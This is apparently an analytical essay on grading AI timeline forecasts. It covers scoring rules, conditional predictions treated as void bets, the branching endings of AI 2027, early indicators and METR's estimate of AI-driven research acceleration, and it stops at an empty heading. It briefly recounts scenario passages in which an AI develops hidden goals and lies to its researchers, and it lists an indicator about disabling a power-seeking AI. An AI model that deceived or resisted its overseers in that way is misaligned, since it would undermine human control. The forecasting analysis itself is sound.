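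If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should succeed by the end of the year. To calculate how many should have succeeded by August 13, we have to assume a path. By then 211 of the 351 days had passed, or 60% of the period. If p is the probability for the whole period and x is the fraction that has passed, a constant rate of arrival gives

S = (1 − p)ˣ

while a rate that rises in proportion to time replaces x with x².

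| Assumed rate | Chance that an 80% task is done by August 13 | Chance that a 20% task is done by August 13 | Expected successes out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 62% | 13% | 3.7 |
| Rising in proportion to time | 44% | 8% | 2.6 |

A rising rate seems more realistic, because AI was improving throughout the year and Cotra had deliberately chosen tasks that it couldn't yet do in January. But neither curve suits every task. One of the 80% tasks was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place from July 10 to 20. Nobody could attempt it before then, and by August most of its 80% belonged in the expected totals. Counting all of it raises them to 3.9 and 2.9.

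The Planned Obsolescence review reports two clear successes, both among the 80% tasks. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was close to what a typical ten-year-old would need. Two other successes were arguable. AI could probably make a simple visual novel, although the examples for sale had probably needed more human help than her rules allowed. In mathematics, AI had met the spirit, if not the letter, of the publishable paper task, which she had given a 20% chance. She considered the outcome of the children's birthday party task unclear.

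The total is therefore between two and four, compared with an expected 2.6 to 3.7. If progress were exactly on her schedule and the tasks were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be about 1.3, so none of these totals would be surprising.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. To test how well the count supports this, we can assume progress was 40% faster. The tasks would then be 84% of the way through her schedule on August 13 instead of 60%, and the expected number of successes would be 4.6 with a constant rate and 4.1 with a rising one. Those totals are only 0.8 to 1.5 higher than on her original schedule, about the size of the random variation.

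Scoring the tasks one by one uses more of the evidence, because a success on a 20% task is more surprising than one on an 80% task. The grader often knows that AI could do a task by August 13 but not when it first could, so the score for a success is ln(1 − S(t)). With only the two clear successes, the results favor her original schedule over the 40% faster one by about 3 to 1. With all four, they favor the original schedule by 1.1 to 1 if the assumed rate is constant, but the faster one by 1.7 to 1 if it rises.

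The count alone therefore doesn't support "30% to 50% faster". It also doesn't show how close AI came on the tasks it hadn't finished. Cotra reached her figure by looking at how far AI had come in each category, including on those unfinished tasks. She thought mathematics was clearly well ahead of her predictions, games and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. A four-minute film seemed close, while an AI that could plan a whole wedding was clearly far off. AI agents had won six of ten runs of the card game Slay the Spire at the easiest setting, but none of 21 at a harder one.

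This extra information is useful, and Cotra is well placed to judge it. She came third of 421 people in the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analyzed. Still, nobody else could reproduce the figure from the ten verdicts. The timing may also have raised it, since she decided to review the forecasts after a burst of mathematical results convinced her that one of them had fallen. A date chosen for that reason tends to catch the count at a high point. She was cautious about extending the result, and wrote that she shouldn't mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, such as the 10% she had given in January to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. (She has since replaced that milestone with a slightly different one, which she calls parity.)

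An informal judgment can also change much sooner than a strict score. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest coding time horizon at the end of 2026, at 50% reliability, was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. On March 5, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The best measured horizon was then about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, so no measured horizon had yet passed her median. A strict grader could say only that the record was unlikely to end the year below 12 hours. She had given that outcome less than 20%, so her interim score would have been between ln 0.8 (−0.22) and ln 1 (0), which is close to perfect.

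Cotra in effect graded her January forecast against a newer forecast. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, because AI had progressed so far by February. She may well be right, but a reader should record this as a change of mind and wait for the measurement before scoring the January forecast.

### How much one deadline can prove

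People tend to overrate the result when a deadline passes. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 40% chance by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift toward the second forecaster by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, because the second gave that outcome 90% and the first gave it 60%. If it happens, they shift toward the first by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The natural logs of these ratios, 0.41 and 1.39, are the differences between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores.

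A reader who starts out thinking that either forecaster is equally likely to be right should put 60% on the cautious one being right after a miss, and 80% on the bold one after a hit. Six independent misses of this kind would be needed to shift the odds by more than 10 to 1, but only two hits. Months that pass without the event before the deadline are weaker evidence than a miss. If the event has a constant chance of arriving at any time, half the period without it shifts the odds by a factor of the square root of 1.5, or about 1.2.

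How much a missed date should count against the bolder of two forecasters depends mainly on how confident that forecaster was. Someone who names 2027 as the most likely year for AGI may have given only a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of that year. If a skeptic gave 2%, a miss barely shifts the odds toward the skeptic, by a factor of 0.98/0.75, or about 1.3. A hit would shift them toward the bolder forecaster by a factor of 0.25/0.02, or 12.5.

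A similar disagreement is due to be settled soon. Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, while Anthropic predicted that it would arrive by then but gave no probability. If Anthropic meant 70%, a miss would shift the odds toward Redwood by a factor of about 3 (0.94/0.30), and a hit would shift them toward Anthropic by a factor of about 12. If it meant 50%, the factors would be about 2 and 8. Bolder forecasts lose more ground when they miss, but unfortunately the boldest ones often come without a probability.

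Misses still matter, because the effects of several misses on unrelated claims multiply. A forecaster who keeps giving 40% to events that then miss their deadlines will soon fall far behind one who gave them 10%. But unrelated claims are hard to find. Paleka and colleagues describe someone who, before the 2024 US election, assumes one result is certain and answers every question about 2025 accordingly. About half the time, this forecaster gets an excellent score on dozens of questions from a single good guess.

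In AI forecasts, the shared cause is usually the general pace of progress. Better models would help with Cotra's films and games as well as her mathematics. If the correlation between her ten tasks were 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the count would rise from about 1.3 to roughly 2.5. The results would then fit almost any pace under serious debate.

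Paleka and colleagues recommend comparing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new starting date each time. Cotra's record shows why. In December 2024 she registered forecasts for the end of 2025. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated annualized AI revenue, expecting about $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion. A year later she underestimated progress on coding. A grader would have judged her too optimistic about capabilities from the 2025 benchmarks alone and too pessimistic from the first months of 2026 alone.

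## Conditional predictions

Many AI forecasts are conditional. For example, someone might predict that AI will automate AI research in 2027 unless governments intervene. Such a prediction works like a bet that is called off if its condition fails, so the forecaster gets no score if governments intervene.

### Void bets and the logician's "if"

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this comparison in the 1930s. According to *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, 2020), de Finetti thought that someone who asserts "if A then C" takes the assertion back when A turns out to be false.

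*Betting on conditionals* (Politzer, Over and Baratgin, 2010) gives an example with three black square chips, one white square chip and three round chips. Mary bets Peter one euro that if a randomly chosen chip is square, it is black. She wins if the chip is a black square, loses if it is a white square, and gets her euro back if it is round. If the chip is square, her chance of winning is 3/4.

Logic textbooks define "if" differently, as the material conditional: "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The sentence is therefore true whenever A is false, so Mary would also win with every round chip, and her chance would rise to 6/7. Hardly anyone understands a bet this way. Politzer and colleagues asked 178 people in a public library about the chips. Almost two-thirds answered 3/4, and only 2% answered 6/7. When people could choose between "wins", "loses" and "called off"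 for a round chip, 79% chose "called off".

Graders give forecasters undeserved credit if they treat a conditional prediction as a material conditional, which counts as true whenever its condition is false. Suppose a forecaster predicts, "If the US and China sign an AI treaty in 2027, all large training runs will stop within a month." The forecaster gives the treaty a 10% chance, and thinks there is only a 20% chance that training would stop if it were signed. The material conditional is false only if the treaty is signed and training continues, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. By their own estimates, the forecaster has a 92% chance of a hit from a claim they think is probably wrong. Listing such a claim as "not contradicted" on a scorecard is the same mistake.

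### How to score one

The grader should score the prediction only if its condition holds. Let c be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier penalty is then

c(p − o)²

where p is the probability of the event given the condition. This is still a proper scoring rule as long as the forecaster can't influence the condition. The forecaster can affect the score only in cases where the condition holds, and does best in those by giving an honest conditional probability.

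The grader should also report how often the conditions held. Otherwise a forecaster could protect a good average by attaching unlikely conditions to every risky claim. An average penalty of 0.10 is weak evidence of skill if only three of 20 predictions were scored and the other 17 were void because their conditions weren't met.

The probability of the condition needs its own score. With the logarithmic score, the two parts add up, because

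ln P(A and B) = ln P(A) + ln P(B given A)

Suppose a bold forecaster puts the chance of no slowdown in AI development at 90%, and the chance of automated AI research in 2027, if there is no slowdown, at 70%. A cautious forecaster puts these chances at 60% and 40%.

| What happens | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown | ln 0.10 = −2.30 | ln 0.40 = −0.92 |
| No slowdown, research automated | ln 0.90 + ln 0.70 = −0.46 | ln 0.60 + ln 0.40 = −1.43 |
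| No slowdown, research not automated | ln 0.90 + ln 0.30 = −1.31 | ln 0.60 + ln 0.60 = −1.02 |

If there is a slowdown, neither forecaster gets a score for the prediction about research, but the bold one is still penalized for being too sure that nobody would slow down. In the last row, the bold forecaster did better on the condition and worse on the research, so both parts of the score are worth publishing along with the total.

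### A story as a chain of conditions

Each chapter of a narrative forecast is usually conditional on the earlier ones happening. In the AI Futures Project's summary of *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain automates coding and speeds up its research. China steals its model, and the US government gets more involved. OpenBrain's AI develops hidden goals, researchers catch it lying to them, and the news leaks. OpenBrain must then decide whether to slow down.

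The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that all the earlier ones happened. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Even at 90% each, the total is only about 35%. The steps don't have to be independent. A critic who multiplies their unconditional probabilities instead will often get a total that is far too low, because a leak, for instance, is much more likely once there is a scandal to leak.

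A low total probability does not refute a story offered as one likely path. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs "one of many possible futures", and they explored many others while writing it. Suppose a story has ten steps, and at each one it takes an 80% branch over a 20% branch. There are 1,024 possible paths, and each path that departs from the story at just one step has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 2.7%. The story would probably be wrong somewhere, but it would be at least four times as likely as any alternative told in the same detail. Its main claim could also come true by another route, since a company could build superintelligence in 2027 without China stealing anything.

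Criticizing a single step is more useful. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticizes the step from AI that can do all of a company's AI research to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Skeptics often think this step will take a long time because AI companies would have to collect data from many other fields. Tadepalli points out that evidence of faster AI research doesn't bear on that dispute. Suppose two people both give the first step a 60% chance of happening in 2027. If one gives the second step a 70% chance of following by the end of the year and the other gives it 20%, their probabilities for both steps happening are 42% and 12%, and the difference comes entirely from the second step.

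### When a later chapter can be graded

A later chapter can be graded only if the earlier ones roughly came true. In November 2026, Abu Baker wrote in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that *AI 2027* was proving wrong about China because it put Chinese models only one to three months behind American ones. A commenter, StanislavKrym, replied that the scenario's mid-2026 chapter puts the gap at six months, which was also roughly the real gap. In the scenario, the gap shrinks to two months only after China steals OpenBrain's model in 2027. Abu Baker accepted the correction.

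To avoid this error, a grader can list the earlier events that each claim depends on. The two-month gap depends on the theft, but not on the 30% rise in the stock market. "Roughly" should allow for delays, so if the theft happened in August 2027 instead of February, the grader could still check whether the gap then shrank. If there were no theft, the grader would void the claim about the smaller gap and count the predicted theft as a miss.

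### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The scenario splits in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that some researchers suspect of working against them. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to a weaker model.

The race and slowdown endings are each conditional on a different decision, but the slowdown ending also assumes that humans remain in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them. They then started from the same point and wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to remain in control. If a real company slowed down and lost control of its AI anyway, that would therefore not contradict the slowdown ending.

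A grader should treat the race ending as the main forecast and ask the authors for a probability for each branch. The 6–4 vote is part of the plot and doesn't mean 60%. Without those probabilities, the authors could claim success whichever ending came closer to events. The grader also needs a "neither" category, because dividing 100% between the two original endings gives zero to every other future. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes one such future, in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it.

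### What counts as a "substantial deliberate slowdown"?

On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave 2027 as the date for AI able to replace a company's human researchers, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They based the date largely on new evidence of how fast research was moving at Anthropic. To grade the prediction, we need rules for deciding what counts as a slowdown, whether it was deliberate, and whether it was substantial.

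"Substantial" is the hardest term to grade. Three weeks later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a simulation from Lifland's group to estimate the effects of several measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed. Some of them are waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model to help build better ones. The last column of this table shows how a grader might rule if "substantial" meant a delay of at least one month.

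| Measure | Median estimated delay | Does the condition still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days | Yes |
| A 14-day waiting period for new models | About 2 weeks | Yes |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | No |

The first measure sounds much larger than its estimated effect, so a grader going by headlines could easily void the forecast without good reason. Lifland calls the 14-day period "non-negligible", but it is unclear whether that means "substantial". One month is an arbitrary threshold, but setting any threshold in advance is better than deciding after the forecast has missed.

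"Deliberate" presumably excludes a chip shortage, but the grader must decide whether it covers a company that holds back a model partly for safety and partly because it is too expensive to run. The grader must also decide whose slowdown counts. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI didn't, the industry as a whole might lose little time. The estimated delays come from the forecasters' own simulation, so someone else should make these decisions, preferably using observable facts such as the length of a waiting period.

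The clause could otherwise excuse a miss. If the AI arrives in 2027, nobody will ask whether a two-week waiting period was substantial. If it doesn't, the forecasters and their supporters will have a reason to say it was. Suppose forecasts like this one are right 60% of the time, and in 40% of cases someone takes a minor measure that doesn't affect the result. A grader who voids the misses in those cases but keeps the hits will record 60 hits and only 24 misses per 100 forecasts, a success rate of 71%. A grader can avoid this bias by voiding both hits and misses when the condition fails. The condition only has to hold until the AI arrives, because a later slowdown can't affect the result.

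Forecasts are also hard to compare when their conditions are worded differently. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, gives a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if it hadn't nearly arrived by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". Amodei has already committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day waiting period. If these conditions are taken literally, that commitment would void the predictions that have them, but probably not the one by Lifland and colleagues.

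Every conditional forecast should also give a probability that its condition will hold, because a slowdown is a real possibility. *DW11's Shortform* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. That request is only weak evidence that anyone will use such tools in 2027.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

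Some forecasters are trying to make their own forecasts fail. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President Vance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues called in July 2026 for the US and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, and Jurkovic argued for a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. If governments or companies act on these calls, the forecasts will have contributed to their own failure.

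Conditional scoring handles pauses fairly well. If there is a pause, the prediction is void and counts as neither a hit nor a miss. The forecaster may say that the warning caused the pause, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. A company whose research has stalled might also call that a pause, so the grader should look for evidence from well before the deadline that the company decided to pause.

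A forecast can also help make itself come true. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps racing partly because China is only two months behind, and an official who reads the scenario and expects a close race may help start one. Similarly, Anthropic is trying to build the powerful AI that it predicted for early 2027.

When publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event, the Brier score may no longer reward honesty. Suppose that announcing p makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecaster who announces 50% will be right about the probability and can expect a penalty of 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the true probability to only 80%, but the expected penalty falls to 0.20, so the forecaster scores better by exaggerating. A warning has the opposite effect on the probability. If announcing p makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.5p, announcing 80% reduces it to 40%, and the only forecast that stays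 correct after publication is about 53%. Most forecasters have far less influence, but the heads of AI companies may have a good deal when they predict their own products.

### Conditional pairs and what they leave out

Metaculus (2023) introduced a question format that makes conditions explicit. Each conditional pair has a "parent" question, the condition, and a "child" question, the event to forecast. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. Metaculus scores only the forecast for the way the parent resolved and voids the other. It later extended the format to child questions about numbers or dates, although the parent must still be a yes-or-no question. A forecaster could give two sets of dates for AGI, one with an international slowdown agreement and one without.

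In one Metaculus example, the parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child question was whether Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion in value by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Two people can agree on the chances of both events and still disagree about how the events are related, and their forecasts on a conditional pair show that disagreement.

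Pairs of conditional forecasts also help people check whether their forecasts are consistent. If Bing had a 25% chance of reaching 5%, the overall chance of the fall would be 0.25 × 56% + 0.75 × 44%, or 47%. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) recommends this kind of calculation for drawing out what experts believe. In its example, someone whose first estimate is 10% finds that their conditional answers imply 13%.

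The gap between 56% and 44% doesn't show that Bing's success would cause Alphabet's decline. Better AI search tools from other companies might have both weakened Google and helped Bing. Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies unless people design them carefully. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the winner of a US election has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, yet the probability of an attack is 1/3 given that one candidate wins and 1/4 given that the other does.

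This matters for forecasts that assume no slowdown, because people are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly. Suppose progress in 2027 is equally likely to be fast or slow. If nobody intervened, AI would automate AI research that year in 90% of the fast cases and 20% of the slow ones, or 55% overall. But governments or companies intervene in time in 60% of the fast cases and only 10% of the slow ones. Among the cases with no intervention, the probability of automated research is

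(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.27/0.65

or about 42%. The 55% describes what would happen if nobody were allowed to intervene, and the 42% describes the cases in which nobody does. "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" could mean either, but void-bet scoring rewards the forecaster who announces 42%. Someone who means the 55% figure should publish both, because the grader will only ever see the cases in which nobody chose to slow down.

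## Choosing early indicators and testing whether they predict anything

A conditional pair shows how strongly a forecaster connects two events. If the parent event will resolve soon and the child is the story's main claim, the parent can serve as an early indicator, a measurement available now that should differ depending on whether the later claim will come true. The indicator doesn't have to cause the outcome. Confounding makes conditional pairs a poor guide to government policy, but it isn't a problem if the goal is only to predict what will happen.

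### Likelihood ratios

The strength of an indicator is its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(observation if the claim will come true) / P(observation if it won't)

Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new odds = old odds × LR

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027. The odds are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Early in 2027, an outside audit will report whether AI has sped up a leading company's progress by at least 50%. The reader thinks the audit has a 50% chance of finding this speedup if the claim will come true and a 10% chance if it won't. A positive finding would therefore multiply the odds by 0.5/0.1, or 5, which raises them to 1.25 and the probability to 56%. A negative finding would multiply the odds by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which lowers the probability to 12%.

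Before the audit, the reader should see a 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 18%, chance of a positive finding. The reader's updated probabilities after a positive and a negative finding, weighted by the chance of each, average to the original 20%. Anyone who expects to become more confident whatever the audit finds has therefore made a mistake.

An indicator can't help a reader choose between two views that give it the same probability. Suppose one person expects automated research in 2027 and another expects it in 2060, and both give a 95% chance that the best score on some coding benchmark will pass 90% by June. If it does, both get an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. But the likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader has no reason to move toward either view. Several of the 2025 checkpoints in *AI 2027* had this weakness.

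People often forget the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the indicator is if the forecast is wrong. An impressive new model is very likely if AGI is two years away, but it is also quite likely if AGI is 20 years away. Nobody has data on past AI takeoffs, so both probabilities have to come from judgment. The fairest way to get them is to ask each side, before the result is known, how likely it is under their own view. After a striking result, skeptics can easily persuade themselves that they expected it, and believers that no skeptic could have.

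### What a question is worth before anyone knows the answer

Likelihood ratios apply once the result is in. Someone choosing which indicators to follow also has to consider how likely each result is. Let u be the current probability of the main claim and c the chance that the indicator comes out positive. Let a and b be the probabilities the forecaster would give the claim after a positive and a negative result. One measure of the question's information value is

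V = c(a − u)² + (1 − c)(b − u)²

V is how much the forecaster expects the answer to reduce their Brier penalty on the main claim. It can be at most u(1 − u), the reduction they would expect from learning the outcome itself. For the audit, V is 0.18 × 0.356² + 0.82 × 0.078², or 0.028, which is about 17% of the maximum of 0.16.

The other rows of this table use equally invented probabilities, with the same 20% starting point.

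| Possible indicator | Chance if research will be automated in 2027 | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Share of maximum information value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finds progress at least 50% faster because of AI | 50% | 10% | 5 | 17% |
| AI revenue doubles by June | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 6% |
| A company dismisses all its human researchers by March | 2% | 0.02% | 100 | 1.5% |
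| A coding benchmark passes 90% by June | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0% |

The mass dismissal would be nearly conclusive evidence, but it will almost certainly not happen by March even if the main claim is true, so the revenue figure is nearly four times as useful. Other formulas, such as one based on the logarithmic score, give different percentages, so a grader should use the same formula for every question being compared.

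### Question clusters

One indicator rarely provides enough evidence to judge a forecast, so graders combine several. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends question clusters, which are sets of short-term questions that are each strongly related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another.

For two indicators, A and B, the combined ratio is

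LR(A and B) = LR(A) × P(B if A and the claim is true) / P(B if A and the claim is false)

Suppose indicators A and B each have a 60% chance of a positive result if the claim that AI research will be automated in 2027 is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. A positive result on either one has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the indicators are otherwise unrelated, two positive results have a combined ratio of 3 × 3, or 9. But if B always matches A, because both are coding tests that reward the same skill, the ratio stays at 3. Between these extremes, a positive A might raise the chance of a positive B to 80% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. The combined ratio is then 3 × 0.8/0.6, or 4.

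Two good indicators will usually be correlated because both depend on the outcome, and that correlation is harmless. Correlation is harmful when it would remain even if we knew the outcome, as when two tests share the same questions or two surveys ask the same employees. A cluster of indicators for automated AI research might combine an outside measure of research speed, a company's hiring of junior researchers, and AI performance on research problems without a clear right answer. Three more coding benchmarks would be easier to collect but would probably add less information.

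### Conditional trees

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find informative questions systematically. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the method, which they tested on the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

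The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would substantially change it. The events had to be at least 10% likely, though they could be conditional on an earlier event. This produced a tree in which each branch leads to a new probability of extinction. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

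Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then gave a probability for each event and estimated how each possible answer would change their view of extinction risk. From these, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how far each person expected to update. As in the formula above, an event that would change a forecaster's view a lot but is extremely unlikely gets a low value. They expressed each value as a percentage of the maximum possible to make questions easier to compare.

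For comparison, they took the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting sites. These are the top five questions from each source:

| Source | Question | Mean share of maximum information value |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| Interviews | AI systems take away many people's basic freedoms or assets | 3.55% |
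| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Interviews | Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% |
| Interviews | Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
| Forecasting sites | Success of work on aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| Forecasting sites | The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Forecasting sites | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
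| Forecasting sites | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Forecasting sites | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten questions from the sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

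The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasting sites, since they don't choose questions for their value as indicators. People may simply want to know who wins the Turing test bet. The comparison is still a useful warning against grading a narrative forecast with whatever questions happen to be popular. Even the best question provided only about 6% of the information in a perfect answer, and most provided far less.

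The second question in the table also shows how much work it takes to make a vague fear checkable. It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several things in a country, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

These values measure how much people *expect* to learn. Nobody has yet checked whether the eight forecasters would change their minds as they predicted, or whether doing so would make their forecasts more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing this once the questions start to resolve in 2030. They also point out that the forecasters made many of their estimates very quickly, about low probabilities and distant dates. The method was expensive, and they recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

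Forecasters may also disagree about whether an indicator makes an outcome more or less likely. In the study, the experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if there were a clear warning that AI is dangerous, such as a serious attempt by an AI to seek power. Will Aldred, commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, found this surprising. A warning is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting. In *AI 2027*, the same leaked evidence of misalignment comes before a race in one ending and a slowdown in the other. A grader who wants to use such a leak as an indicator should first have each forecaster commit to whether it would make the predicted outcome more or less likely.

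### Does early accuracy carry over?

Readers often want to judge the forecaster as well as the forecast. The evidence is mixed on whether someone who was right about AI in 2025 is more likely to be right about 2030.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts gave both short-term forecasts and estimates of long-term risks to humanity. After 38 of the short-term questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their long-run risk estimates. Neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters can therefore cite those results as evidence for their view, though one group may still be closer to the truth about the risk. Many people also disagree about extinction because they disagree about whether humans could control a superintelligent AI, and a question about next year's technology would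 have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for that dispute.

The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI analyzed, gave a similar result for timelines. Among its 421 forecasters, those who expected advanced AI soon and those who expected it much later scored about equally. This makes sense if they disagreed mainly about what comes after high benchmark scores.

Todd's October 2026 comparison found that superforecasters were cautious, company heads were slightly too optimistic, and AI experts fell in between. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies had passed by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

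These findings are compatible because the survey covered only 2025, while Todd's period included most of 2026, when progress was unusually fast. Bold forecasters do well in fast periods, so Todd's 18 months are closer to one independent test than to dozens. Company heads also have inside information. Todd's ranking is a good reason to discount superforecasters' caution about AI revenue and test scores over the next year or two. It is a much weaker reason to accept a company head's prediction of superintelligence, since none of the groups has a track record on that.

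### An indicator that nobody could measure well

An indicator with a high likelihood ratio in theory is of little use if nobody can measure it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's favorite was coding uplift among programmers at AI companies. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder. If uplift is U now, the excess doubles every d months, and an automated coder needs an uplift of U*, the wait is

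d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a target of 20. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the arrival of an automated coder in May 2028.

But the starting value was uncertain. A METR study published in February found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April gave an average of 4. The formula gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and the same doubling time. It gives May 2027 with a starting value of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling time that the AI Futures Project derived from staff surveys. The indicator is closely connected to the outcome, but its measurement error alone moves the date by two years.

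### METR's estimate

METR then got much better access. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, that index had risen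 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Faster progress is a good indicator of automated research only if AI is causing it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

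From this, Lifland and colleagues derived an acceleration due to AI of 1.7. A simple calculation roughly agrees, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72. They estimated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, their broad comparison had still put progress behind the scenario. Part of the reversal comes from the new evidence and part from judging the scenario by one indicator instead of an average of many. This indicator probably deserves more weight than the others for a story in which AI research speeds itself up, but a grader should still publish the average next to it.

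The forecast and the measurement also need to be in the same units. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes overall AI progress to both training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supply half the progress and compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. The 50% faster algorithmic progress that *AI 2027* describes for early 2026 would raise the overall pace by only 25% if algorithms supplied half of it. A grader who compared that 50% with METR's overall figure would overstate how far reality was behind the forecast or understate how far it was ahead.

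The speedup in researchers' labor must be larger still, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so she squares the speedup in algorithms, turning a range of 2 to 3 into 4 to 9 for labor. She raises this to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

### How the new date followed from the estimate

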